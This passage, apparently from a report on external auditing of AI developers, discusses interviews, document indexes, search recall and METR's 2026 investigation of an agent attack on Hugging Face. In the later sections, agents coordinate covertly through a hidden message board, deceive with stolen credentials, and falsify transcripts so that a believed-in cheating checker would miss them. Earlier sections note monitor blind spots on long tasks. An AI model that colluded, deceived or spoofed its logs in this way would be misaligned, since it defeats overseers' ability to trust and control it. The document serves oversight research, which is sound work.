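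For outside assessment, the most serious limit is that the law does not protect reports to outside assessors. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues who have authority to deal with the problem. An engineer who takes the same evidence to the attorney general and to METR is protected under this law only for the report to the attorney general.

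Lawmakers could close that gap by also protecting staff who speak to assessors working under an agreement with the developer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for something similar, an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Developers would reasonably worry that staff could then give trade secrets to any group that called itself an assessor. Limiting the protection to disclosures to assessors who already have an agreement and have promised confidentiality would address most of that concern.

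### Silence, mistakes and grudges

Legal protection won't get employees to disclose everything, because fear of retaliation is only one reason they keep quiet. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They worried about punishment, but also about seeming negative and about damaging relationships. The sample was small and not random, but the result is plausible. An assessor can make speaking up feel more ordinary by asking everyone to name the weakest part of the safety case, so that nobody has to volunteer a criticism.

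Employees also make mistakes. An engineer may remember the wrong month, repeat a rumour or misunderstand a system another team runs. She may be sincerely alarmed by something a colleague could easily explain. Before reporting a concern as fact, the assessor should therefore seek an explanation from other staff without revealing who raised it.

A staff member's grudge is a reason to check their claim carefully, but not to ignore it. Someone who lost a promotion may exaggerate, but may also be the only person angry enough to mention a real problem. Assessors can rarely judge motives reliably, and it is usually easier to ask, "What could I look at that would show whether you are right?" A person whose account is true can often name a log or a witness.

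These checks work better for what employees report than for what they leave out. If nobody mentions a problem in 20 interviews, the assessor should consider how many of those people would have known about one and whether they felt free to speak. It could also contact interviewees six months later to find out whether the company has treated them differently. If several have lost their jobs or been moved to worse ones, the assessor should be less reassured if nobody reports a problem in the next round of interviews.

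### Looking for the chat incident and the unwritten concern

In case (c), three engineers know about the misused password. If the developer has 1,000 technical staff and the assessor interviews 30 at random, the assessor has about a 9% chance of meeting any of the three. If all three are on the 20-person team that manages the agents' passwords, and the assessor learns of that team, interviewing five of its members at random raises the chance to 60%.

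Meeting one of the engineers isn't enough, because they thought the event too minor for an incident report and may have forgotten it. Asking about the last password they changed outside the normal schedule is more likely to remind them than asking about "incidents". The engineer can then name the chat channel and roughly the week, and the assessor can request what the three wrote at the time, which will be more reliable than anybody's memory. This is a fairly easy case for an interviewer because none of the engineers has to accuse anyone.

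In case (d), the engineer has told only one colleague about her doubts over monitoring in very long tasks. Only interviews and tips can reveal her suspicion directly. If she and the colleague both belong to a monitoring team of 12, six random interviews have a 77% chance of including at least one of them. For so small a team, the assessor should interview all 12 and ask each person when they would trust the monitor least.

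She might not send a tip. She has no proof, and she might reasonably doubt that SB 53 would protect her, since her suspicion may not amount to reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. It is much easier for her to answer a question that the assessor asks everyone on the team.

Her suspicion may be wrong, but the assessor could test it by planting the same harmful actions in 50 short tasks and 50 very long ones and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 45 in the short tasks and 20 in the long ones, the finding no longer depends on her word. The assessor could publish that result even under terms like Apollo Research's, because it established the finding independently, and it wouldn't have to mention that anyone on the team suggested the test.

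## Indexes of what documents exist

When an engineer mentions a chat channel or a spreadsheet in an interview, the assessor learns of a specific record to request. A document index, which lists and briefly describes the records that exist, could provide thousands of such leads at once. Like a library catalogue, it would let the assessor find records they had not heard of and see each one's title and subject, but not its text.

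Each index entry adds a record to K, the evidence that the assessor knows enough about to request, even if the developer refuses to open it. Charnock and colleagues point out that lawyers and other staff may have to find, review and redact documents before an assessor can read them. An index can also limit this work to the records that the assessor picks.

Assessors also need an index to take a fair sample. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the simulated tasks that a developer uses in training. Whoever draws that sample needs a complete list of the tasks, because a task missing from the list can't be selected.

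### Maps of systems and custodians

Lawyers preparing for a lawsuit often begin with a data map, which lists the systems where a company stores information but not the individual documents in them. It also lists the custodians, the people or systems that hold records that may be relevant. The company's lawyers and IT staff build the map, usually by questioning each department. For each system, it should give the name, the kinds of records inside, the teams that use it, the person who runs it, the dates it covers and how long it keeps records before deleting them.

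The law already requires parts of a data map. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company that describes its supporting documents instead of supplying copies must give their category and location. It must also identify any electronic sources it isn't searching because of the burden or cost. In Europe, data protection law requires larger companies to keep a record of how they use personal data, including, where possible, when they plan to erase it. A developer that operates there should therefore already have some of the information for a data map.

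The deletion times are particularly useful in case (e), the deleted log. If the assessor had received the map in March, it would have seen that agent logs are deleted after 30 days and could have asked the developer to keep them. In case (c), the map would show that the team managing passwords also uses a chat system, so the assessor could look there as well as in the official incident log.

To find systems missing from the map, the assessor can compare it with a list kept for another purpose. Employees usually sign in to their work software through a central login system. If the login system lists 140 applications and the map lists 120, the assessor can ask about the other 20. The assessor can also check the map against the organisation chart, because a team with no system on the map must keep its records somewhere.

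### Registers of models, training runs, tests and incidents

A register has one line for each model, training run, test or incident. Software should create the entries for models, runs and tests, because a person who fills in a register afterwards may decide something wasn't worth including. Incidents are harder to record this way, since somebody usually has to notice and report them.

In case (b), the dropped result, the entry for the first run of the hacking test might look like this:

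| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | T-0417 |
| Started | 4 March 2026, 14:10 |
| Model version | Internal model M6, checkpoint 31 |
| Owner | Cyber evaluations team, with the engineer's name |
| Purpose | Hacking test for the danger threshold, test version 1 |
| Status | Finished; repeated with test version 2 as T-0423 |
| Location | Test results store, folder 0417; kept until March 2029 |

The entry leaves out the score, but the assessor, who has received only the score from T-0423, can now see that the same checkpoint completed an earlier version of the test. The assessor can ask for the earlier score and the notes on the repair, and a refusal would be grounds for suspicion.

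Each run's status should record what happened, such as "finished" or "stopped after two hours". If an engineer could enter "invalid", the assessor might skip a run that deserved a closer look.

The testing system should issue the number when a run starts, before anyone knows the result. If the register then goes from T-0416 to T-0418, somebody has removed an entry. Accountants number invoices in advance for the same reason. A run outside the testing system gets no number, so the assessor also has to check the register against computing records. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power, so this check will work better at some companies than at others.

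Medicine provides good evidence that registers can expose unpublished results. Drug companies must register with the FDA any trials they intend to use to seek approval. In 2008 Erick Turner and his colleagues compared 74 registered trials of antidepressants with the published literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

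Turner's team had the list of trials and the FDA's reviews of their results. From the list alone, the team could have found that 23 trials were unpublished, but not that 22 of them were unfavourable. An AI assessor with only a register could likewise identify unpublished evaluations, but would need to see the scores to know whether they were unfavourable.

An entry also doesn't prove that anyone acted on a problem. Equifax, a credit-rating company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

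### Lists of withheld documents

When a company in a US lawsuit withholds a document as privileged, it must say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to judge the claim. Its lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which typically lists each document's date, author, recipients, type and general subject, and the reason for withholding it.

American courts developed a stricter list for people who request government records. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked for the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused and submitted an official's sworn statement that the documents were exempt from disclosure. In Vaughn v. Rosen (1973), a federal appeals court objected that Vaughn could not argue effectively about documents only the government had seen. It required the government to itemise and index them, and to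 match each claimed exemption to the part of a document it covered. Lawyers call the result a Vaughn index.

An index that lists withheld material page by page would help AI assessors. If one page of a 40-page incident report describes a model's secret architecture, the developer should list that page as withheld and hand over the other 39. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give a reason for each refusal, and those reasons would supply much of the content for such an index.

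But a list of withheld documents reveals little unknown evidence, because it includes only documents that the developer found, considered relevant and decided to keep back. In case (b), the engineer who considers the first run irrelevant would not put it on the list. The assessor may notice an omission if an email mentions an attachment that the developer has neither supplied nor listed. The assessor can also ask for totals. If the developer collected 5,000 documents, handed over 4,600 and listed 300 as withheld, it should explain what happened to the other 100.

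### Full-text indexes built by software

Software can build an index by reading every file it can open. The index lists which files contain each word, and records each file's location, author and dates. The developer's IT staff would normally have to run the software, because it needs permission to read nearly everything, but the assessor should help decide which systems it covers.

The assessor could use this index without reading the files. In case (c), the assessor might search for messages containing both "agent" and "password" and receive only the number of matches for each channel and week. If one channel has 11 matches on a single afternoon and the incident log has no entry for that day, the assessor can ask to read those messages. The search would still miss relevant messages whose wording the assessor did not anticipate.

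An assessor can check an index for omissions by comparing it with each system's own count of its contents. If the chat system holds 40 million messages and the index covers 38 million, the other two million may be in private channels, or they may be images and recordings that the indexing software couldn't read. The software should list every file it failed to read, so that the assessor knows which files the searches miss.

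An AI model could also write a one-line description of each file, which would help with titles such as "notes_final2". Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-powered summaries or analyses for information that is too sensitive to share directly. Cost could be a problem. Charnock and colleagues report that AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries in the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $400,000. That is at most about 33 cents per message board entry, and at that rate 40 million chat messages would cost about $13 million. Describing a message should be much cheaper than investigating it, and a plain word index doesn't need an AI model.

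It is a more serious problem if the developer uses its own model to describe the files, because the model might be describing records of its own misbehaviour. A mistaken or misleading description could keep the assessor from finding those records. The assessor should compare a random sample of the descriptions with the files, or have another company's model describe the files.

### Which records are easiest to list

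Gomez and colleagues divide the information that an internal auditor might need into four categories, which they take from earlier work on outside reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. They rate how risky it would be to share each category. The last column gives a separate estimate of how easy each category would be to list.

| Category | Examples | Security risk of sharing | Ease of listing |
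|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | Easy, because there are few documents and somebody formally issues each one |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate | Fairly easy for official versions, harder for a team's own notes |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records, staff messages | Medium to high | Hard, because staff create much of it informally or never write it down |
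| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results, details of infrastructure | Highest | Mostly easy, because computer systems create and label the records |

Technical records are the most dangerous to share but among the easiest to list. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could do great harm with them. They could do far less harm with a register entry showing that the weights exist, who can use them and when they last changed. Developers who worry about security therefore have a good reason to offer an index before the records.

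Operational information is the hardest category to list, but assessors badly need it. Gomez and colleagues argue that nothing else can reveal where people's behaviour differs from written procedures. An index of every policy and test run could still omit the chat messages in case (c), so it can't replace interviews.

Structural records are the best place to start. Gomez and colleagues consider them the clearest case for unrestricted access, because they carry little risk and auditors need them to plan their work. An organisation chart shows an assessor which teams should appear in the data map and whom to ask about each register.

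### What anyone has tried

No AI developer or assessor appears to have published a trial of using any of these four kinds of index to find undisclosed evidence. METR's staff at Anthropic may already use the company's internal search tools, but nobody has published how much of the company's records those tools cover.

Some of the technology for searching confidential material exists. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops software that lets people analyse data they aren't allowed to see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined's infrastructure was used to study social media recommendation algorithms with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, and to evaluate advanced models with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

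OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* comes closer to a searchable index. It describes how OpenMined and EleutherAI, an AI research group, demonstrated a way for outside evaluators to query a private training dataset without access to the model or to sensitive data. An assessor might search a developer's internal messages in a similar way. But the evaluators already knew that the dataset existed, and an assessor looking for omissions needs help finding out what exists. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* likewise describes confidential testing of a model that the evaluators already knew about.

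Charnock and colleagues credit 2026 proposals on embedded assessment from OpenMined and Transluce with identifying technical priorities and pilot methods. Their own paper includes a list of records, such as changes in agents' permissions. The list is useful for designing a register, but an assessor can't use it to find out which records a particular developer has.

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, which starts in early December 2026, would be a good place for a small trial of an index. The published terms don't mention a list of the evaluations that OpenAI did not select. Transluce could ask for one, with a date, owner and purpose for each evaluation but no results. OpenAI could probably produce it in a few days, and any refusal would appear in Transluce's report.

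### Vague titles, secret entries and private channels

An index is of little use if its entries are too vague. "Project Heron follow-up" could refer to a failed safety test or a routine meeting. The court in Vaughn v. Rosen was right to insist on specific descriptions. Fixed fields help make entries specific, especially when software fills them in. The assessor can also open 20 vaguely titled records at random. If five of them concern safety, the assessor should ask the developer to describe the rest more specifically.

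An assessor can find many records accidentally left out of the index by comparing it with login systems, computing records and message counts. These comparisons won't reveal a file that an employee keeps only on a personal laptop, or a test that a determined manager runs on equipment missing from every list. The assessor should therefore not describe the index as complete.

Developers can reasonably object that the descriptions themselves may reveal secrets. From an entry with a codename, a start date and the number of chips, a competitor could estimate when the next model will arrive and how large it will be. Charnock and colleagues also warn that documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them with an assessor. An index could be especially useful to people suing the developer, because it would show them which documents to demand.

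Developers can manage much of this risk. They could let assessors read the index only on company premises, and entries could give the number of chips as a range. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate, and a developer could limit access to an index in the same way. These precautions would not stop a court from ordering disclosure, so a law that requires indexes should also restrict their use in unrelated lawsuits.

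Sometimes even the existence of a record is secret. In the 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency refused to confirm or deny that it had records about its efforts to suppress news stories on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1976 an appeals court required the agency to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could not answer. An AI developer with a model too secret to describe could at least tell the assessor, for example, that its register has 212 entries and that it is withholding three of them, and give its reasons, so that the assessor knows its information is incomplete.

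Another risk, which Charnock and colleagues mention, is that employees will censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that assessors can't observe. The developer could reduce this risk by showing assessors only dates, channels and numbers of matches until they give a reason to read particular messages. The assessor could also watch for sudden changes in message volume. If a team that normally sends 400 messages a week sends 90 in the week after indexing begins, the assessor should ask whether the team was on holiday or had moved to a private app.

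No index will include a conversation engineers have about a problem over lunch, and indexing every message could make such conversations more common. A developer might therefore do better to start with automatic registers of models and tests, which record what computers did and give staff less reason to fear writing to one another.

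## Searching large collections and estimating what was missed

An assessor may learn from an index that a chat system holds 40 million messages, but somebody still has to find the few that matter. Recall and precision measure how well a search does this. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Suppose a developer's files contain 50 messages about agents misusing passwords, and a search returns 40 messages, 30 of which are on that subject. Its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

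The assessor can work out precision by reading the 40 messages. Recall is harder to work out because it depends on 20 messages that the search did not return. But an assessor who has the whole collection can sample it to estimate how much a search missed.

### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a system that held roughly 350,000 pages from a large corporate lawsuit. Lawyers described what they needed for the defence, and trained staff searched for it. The lawyers kept asking for new searches until they were satisfied they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the documents the searches had not returned, and had the lawyers judge their relevance without knowing where they came from. The searches had found less than 20% of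 the relevant documents. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) confirms that the searchers had believed the figure was over 75%.

High precision probably encouraged this belief. About four in five of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, so the searches seemed to be working well, and the results showed no sign of what was missing.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same event in different words. The lawsuit concerned an accident, and the company's critics used that word. Employees who had been involved, and might have been to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A search for "accident" therefore tended to miss their messages, which mattered most.

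Salton (1986) lists several ways to raise recall, including adding synonyms, adding broader terms, and cutting off word endings so that a search for "accident" also finds "accidental". But in the system that Blair and Maron tested, users had to supply the synonyms themselves, and few people would think of "difficulty" as a synonym for "accident".

This evidence comes from one lawsuit and a search system that is now 40 years old. Modern software is much better at recognising related words. But the lawyers' overconfidence is harder to dismiss as outdated, because an assessor today still sees only what a search returns.

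### Software that learns what is relevant

Lawyers later began using technology-assisted review, in which people mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software uses their decisions to classify or rank the rest. The TREC Legal Track, a series of evaluations run by a US government standards agency, let researchers test such methods on the same documents. In 2009 these were 569,034 emails from Enron.

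In a 2011 paper, the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack compared the best results from that trial with review by people who read every document. Over five topics, the technology-assisted reviews had average recall of about 77% and precision of 85%, against 59% and 32% for the human readers. The technology-assisted reviews required people to read only about 2% of the documents. Cormack's own team produced some of the winning results, so he was not a neutral judge, but the paper did a lot to persuade lawyers that reading everything was not the safest method.

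Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails in that trial were relevant, depending on the topic (Cormack and Grossman, 2026, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*). That is encouraging for assessors, who will often be looking for something rare. But even 0.3% of the collection is about 1,700 emails, whereas the misused password in case (c) may have produced five messages.

Language models can now classify documents from a written description of what is relevant. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues argue in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) that lawyers need empirical data to judge whether this method is useful and defensible. In June 2026, Keeling and others at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison using 45,004 documents from an opioid industry archive. A language model tool classified all the documents, and a 24-person team separately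 reviewed documents in an order chosen by older machine-learning software.

To measure recall, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant. The language model had found 88% of these and the conventional process 64%. Precision was low for both, at 29% for the model and 39% for the conventional process. Because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents, the recall figures are quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 78% to 94% for the model and 52% to 75% for the conventional process.

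Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the headline comparison was unfair. In the conventional process, human reviewers made the final decisions and rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant. If the same reviewers had also filtered the language model's choices, its recall would have fallen to about 60%, slightly below the conventional process. Without the reviewers, the older software would have reached 97%, but mainly because it had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman also found that an older method, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, roughly matched the language model. They developed that method themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

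Readers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Of all the documents that either the expert or the review team called relevant, both agreed on only 32%. In earlier studies, this overlap was between 16% and 35% for pairs of professional reviewers, and between 60% and 81% when one expert judged the same documents twice. So "88% recall" means finding 88% of the documents that one person considers relevant. Before a large search, two assessors should judge the same hundred documents separately and discuss any disagreements.

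The opioid lawsuits also received a lot of press coverage, so the language model may have learned about them in training, but an AI developer's unreported incidents would be new to it. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron concludes from the Redgrave study that "classification was never the hard part". This applies even more to an assessor, who may not know what to ask the software to look for.

### What a clean sample can rule out

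Suppose an assessor reads 3,000 messages chosen at random from a million and finds nothing relevant. If a share x of all the messages is relevant, the chance that n random messages include none of them is (1 − x)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿˣ. This chance falls to 5% when nx is about 3, so the assessor can be 95% confident that the relevant share is no more than about 3/n. In this example, that limit is about 0.1%, or 1,000 of the million messages.

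With 3,000 clean messages, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 1,000 messages in a collection of a million. The limit assumes that the reader recognises every relevant message. If the reader recognises only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1,700 messages.

Random sampling is a very poor way to find a single incident. If five of the million messages discuss the misused password, each has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%. The assessor would need to read around 450,000 messages to have a 95% chance of catching one.

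Narrowing the collection first would be far more efficient. If a list of unscheduled password changes points to certain teams and weeks, the five messages may be among just 6,000. A random half of those would include at least one of the five 97% of the time, and the assessor might as well read all 6,000. A random sample of the whole collection is still worth taking, because it can reveal a common problem that nobody suspected.

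### Checking the rejected pile

After a search, the assessor can sample the documents that the search rejected. Suppose the search found 400 relevant documents and rejected 100,000 others. The assessor reads 1,500 of the rejected documents at random and finds three that are relevant, which is 0.2%. If the same share holds for all 100,000, the search missed about 200 relevant documents. The collection would then contain about 600 relevant documents, and recall would be 400/600, or about 67%.

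A developer could truthfully describe the same result by saying that 99.8% of the rejected documents were irrelevant, without revealing that the search had missed a third of the relevant ones. Assessors should always convert such a percentage into the number of relevant documents missed and compare that with the number found.

An estimate based on three documents is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 40 to 580, so recall could be anywhere between 41% and 91%. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the search could still have missed about 200, based on the limit of 3/1,500. The assessor could then have claimed recall of at least 67%, but not that the search had found nearly everything.

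The three documents may be more useful than the percentage. If they all call the event "the Tuesday thing", the assessor can search for that phrase, then take a fresh sample of the remaining documents.

### Comparing two searches

Two independent searches of the same collection give another estimate of how many documents were missed. Suppose one assessor finds 40 relevant documents with a keyword search. A colleague who hasn't seen those results finds 30 by following the messages of particular engineers, and 20 documents appear on both lists. The colleague found half of the first assessor's 40 documents, which suggests that the colleague's method finds about half of all the relevant documents, so the total is about 60. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which here gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the searches found 50 different documents, so about 10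 have not been found.

The calculation assumes that a document found by one search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because some documents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents, and 40 of them are voice recordings that neither assessor can search. The two lists could be the same as if the recordings did not exist, and the estimate would still be 60. When both searches miss the same hard-to-find documents, the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

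The estimate can also be too high. If the keyword search covered mainly chat messages and the colleague read mainly incident reports, both might find only two of the same documents, and the formula would give 600. Assessors should use different methods on the same material, and treat the estimate as a warning about how much they may have missed. None of these calculations covers records that the developer never put into the collection.

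### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

All of these difficulties came up in the summer of 2026, when outsiders investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test on AI agents that it meant to keep separate from one another. Many of them found a way to leave messages in an internal software store, and some used these messages to organise the attack. METR published the findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

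OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, the full extent of the damage, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

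The agreed dates excluded important events. OpenAI's report on the incident describes agents leaving each other messages in the software store in May, and agents breaking into more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. METR also had little evidence from the first part of the agreed period. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, and METR saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI attested that METR was missing no critical steps from those days. The end date was better supported, because Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with that.

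Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Checking the report's claims was also outside their scope.

### How two days became six

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning, and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how complete it was.

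On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a detailed list of the data it would need to be more certain. METR offered to continue without this data if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that a complete set would take substantial extra time to assemble. It invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August to discuss how it had built the existing dataset and to continue their analysis.

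During that visit, the investigators checked how much of the activity the transcripts missed. OpenAI had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of particular vulnerabilities. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI looked more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

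METR warned in its second draft that it could be missing important events. In response, OpenAI collected every test transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board, and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.

On the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra data that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The data also let them follow projects from one agent to another, and they discovered that they had mistaken an agent's name for that of a project phase. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a report that didn't mention the falsified records.

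METR's handling of the gap is a good model for other assessors. A developer can easily answer a general complaint that data may be missing with a general assurance, but it was much harder for OpenAI to leave unanswered a published report saying that the investigators had seen a minority of the activity. OpenAI also deserves credit for checking the figure and acting on it, since the agreement did not require it to provide more.

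### Estimating the coverage

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger set with 100 new messages. An AI agent working for them traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that wrote each one. For another six, it identified the agent responsible, or a script that the agent had written, but not the action. In some of these six cases, the transcript ended too early, or a computing session had reset and wiped part of the record. It could not trace the remaining message.

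METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board in the main week, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 messages supports these figures only loosely. With 99 of the 100 traced to an agent, there is 95% confidence that the true share is above about 95%. With 93 traced to an action, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 97%. METR also estimated from the timing of resets that the resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity, which is consistent with the tracing test.

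This test is strong because it compares two sets of records produced in different ways. The agents wrote the messages for each other, while OpenAI's systems recorded the transcripts. But the test starts from messages on the main board, so it can't detect an agent that never used that board. The search that selected the transcripts can also miss such an agent, because it looked for mentions of the board. Overlapping searches have this weakness when they miss the same hard-to-find items.

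METR looked for other channels and found agents passing information through other parts of the software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. METR thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. It judged from its transcript scans that channels outside the store carried a small minority of the traffic.

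A second outside investigation could have provided a real overlap estimate. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation as the only external one, so there is no independent list of findings to compare with METR's.

### Several counts of the same messages

Published accounts of the message board give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
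|---|---|
| About 20 million | All files and folders in the part of the software store that contained the board |
| About 1.2 million | Entries with the prefix that agents used for messages |
| About 150,000 | Entries in the partial reconstruction that METR had on its first visit |
| About 110,000 | Messages that METR's software extracted from transcripts, including duplicates and failed attempts to post |
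| Over 70,000 | Separate messages and files on the board |
| About 63,000 | Separate messages, without files |
| About 5,900 | Files, which agents had split into about a million entries |

Most of the difference comes from files. Agents could post only short entries, so they cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR's headline figure of over 70,000 messages and files is the sum of 63,000 messages, 5,900 files and a few thousand items it could not classify. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the total as 70,000 messages rather than messages and files.

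In METR's breakdown by type, the categories other than files add up to about 70,000, not 63,000, and METR does not explain the difference. This hardly affects the conclusions, but it shows why assessors should define what they are counting before they report what share they have read. Someone who read all 70,000 messages and files could report having read everything, or only 6% if they wrongly counted raw entries.

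### A missing model and false transcripts

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody could repeat part of the test to check an explanation. The investigators had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written at the time.

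Some of those records were false. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause.

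METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments. Its scan missed some known examples, so the true number is probably higher. METR also acknowledged that skilful falsification might leave nothing to find. Its best argument against this possibility is that it saw no cases of intermediate sophistication, which it would have expected to see if some agents had gone much further.

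OpenAI's report says that agents tried to manipulate the records of their commands, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding that agents put false outputs into some transcripts. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a finished log, and METR found no successful case of that either. Or OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different logs from the transcripts that METR received. On whether some transcripts contain false outputs, METR's evidence is more convincing because METR gives a count and a specific example.

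False records are worse than missing ones for estimating recall. A tracing test can reveal that a transcript is missing, but a transcript with a false entry still counts as found. To catch false entries, an assessor could check a sample of important commands against a separate record, such as the network traffic those commands should have caused.

### Letting AI read the evidence

No small team could have read this material unaided. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, and is about three-quarters of an English word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain almost a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need about 35 years to read them.

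The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. They ran 12 scans over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. The software picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up the results. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing and raised METR's rate limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

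The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

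Bias in AI readers may be a greater problem than carelessness. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

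GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was asking a model to report on the misconduct of its own copies. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. Another company's model would be a useful check, as it would for an index. Some developers will object to sending transcripts to a competitor's model, but they could run an openly available model on their own computers.

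METR tested some parts of its analysis well. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. It then hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with its estimate. The typical error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. But METR published no similar measure of recall for its 12 scans, so readers cannot tell what share of the deceptive behaviour the scans found.

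Assessors could measure this by hiding known examples among the transcripts before a scan. If the software finds 30 of 50 planted cases, its recall for cases of that kind is about 60%. Two models could also scan the same material separately. Suppose one flags 96 transcripts and the other flags 80, with 64 flagged by both. The overlap formula gives an estimated total of 120, eight more than the two models found together. Again, the estimate would be too low if both models missed the same subtle cases, which is quite likely if they learned from similar text.

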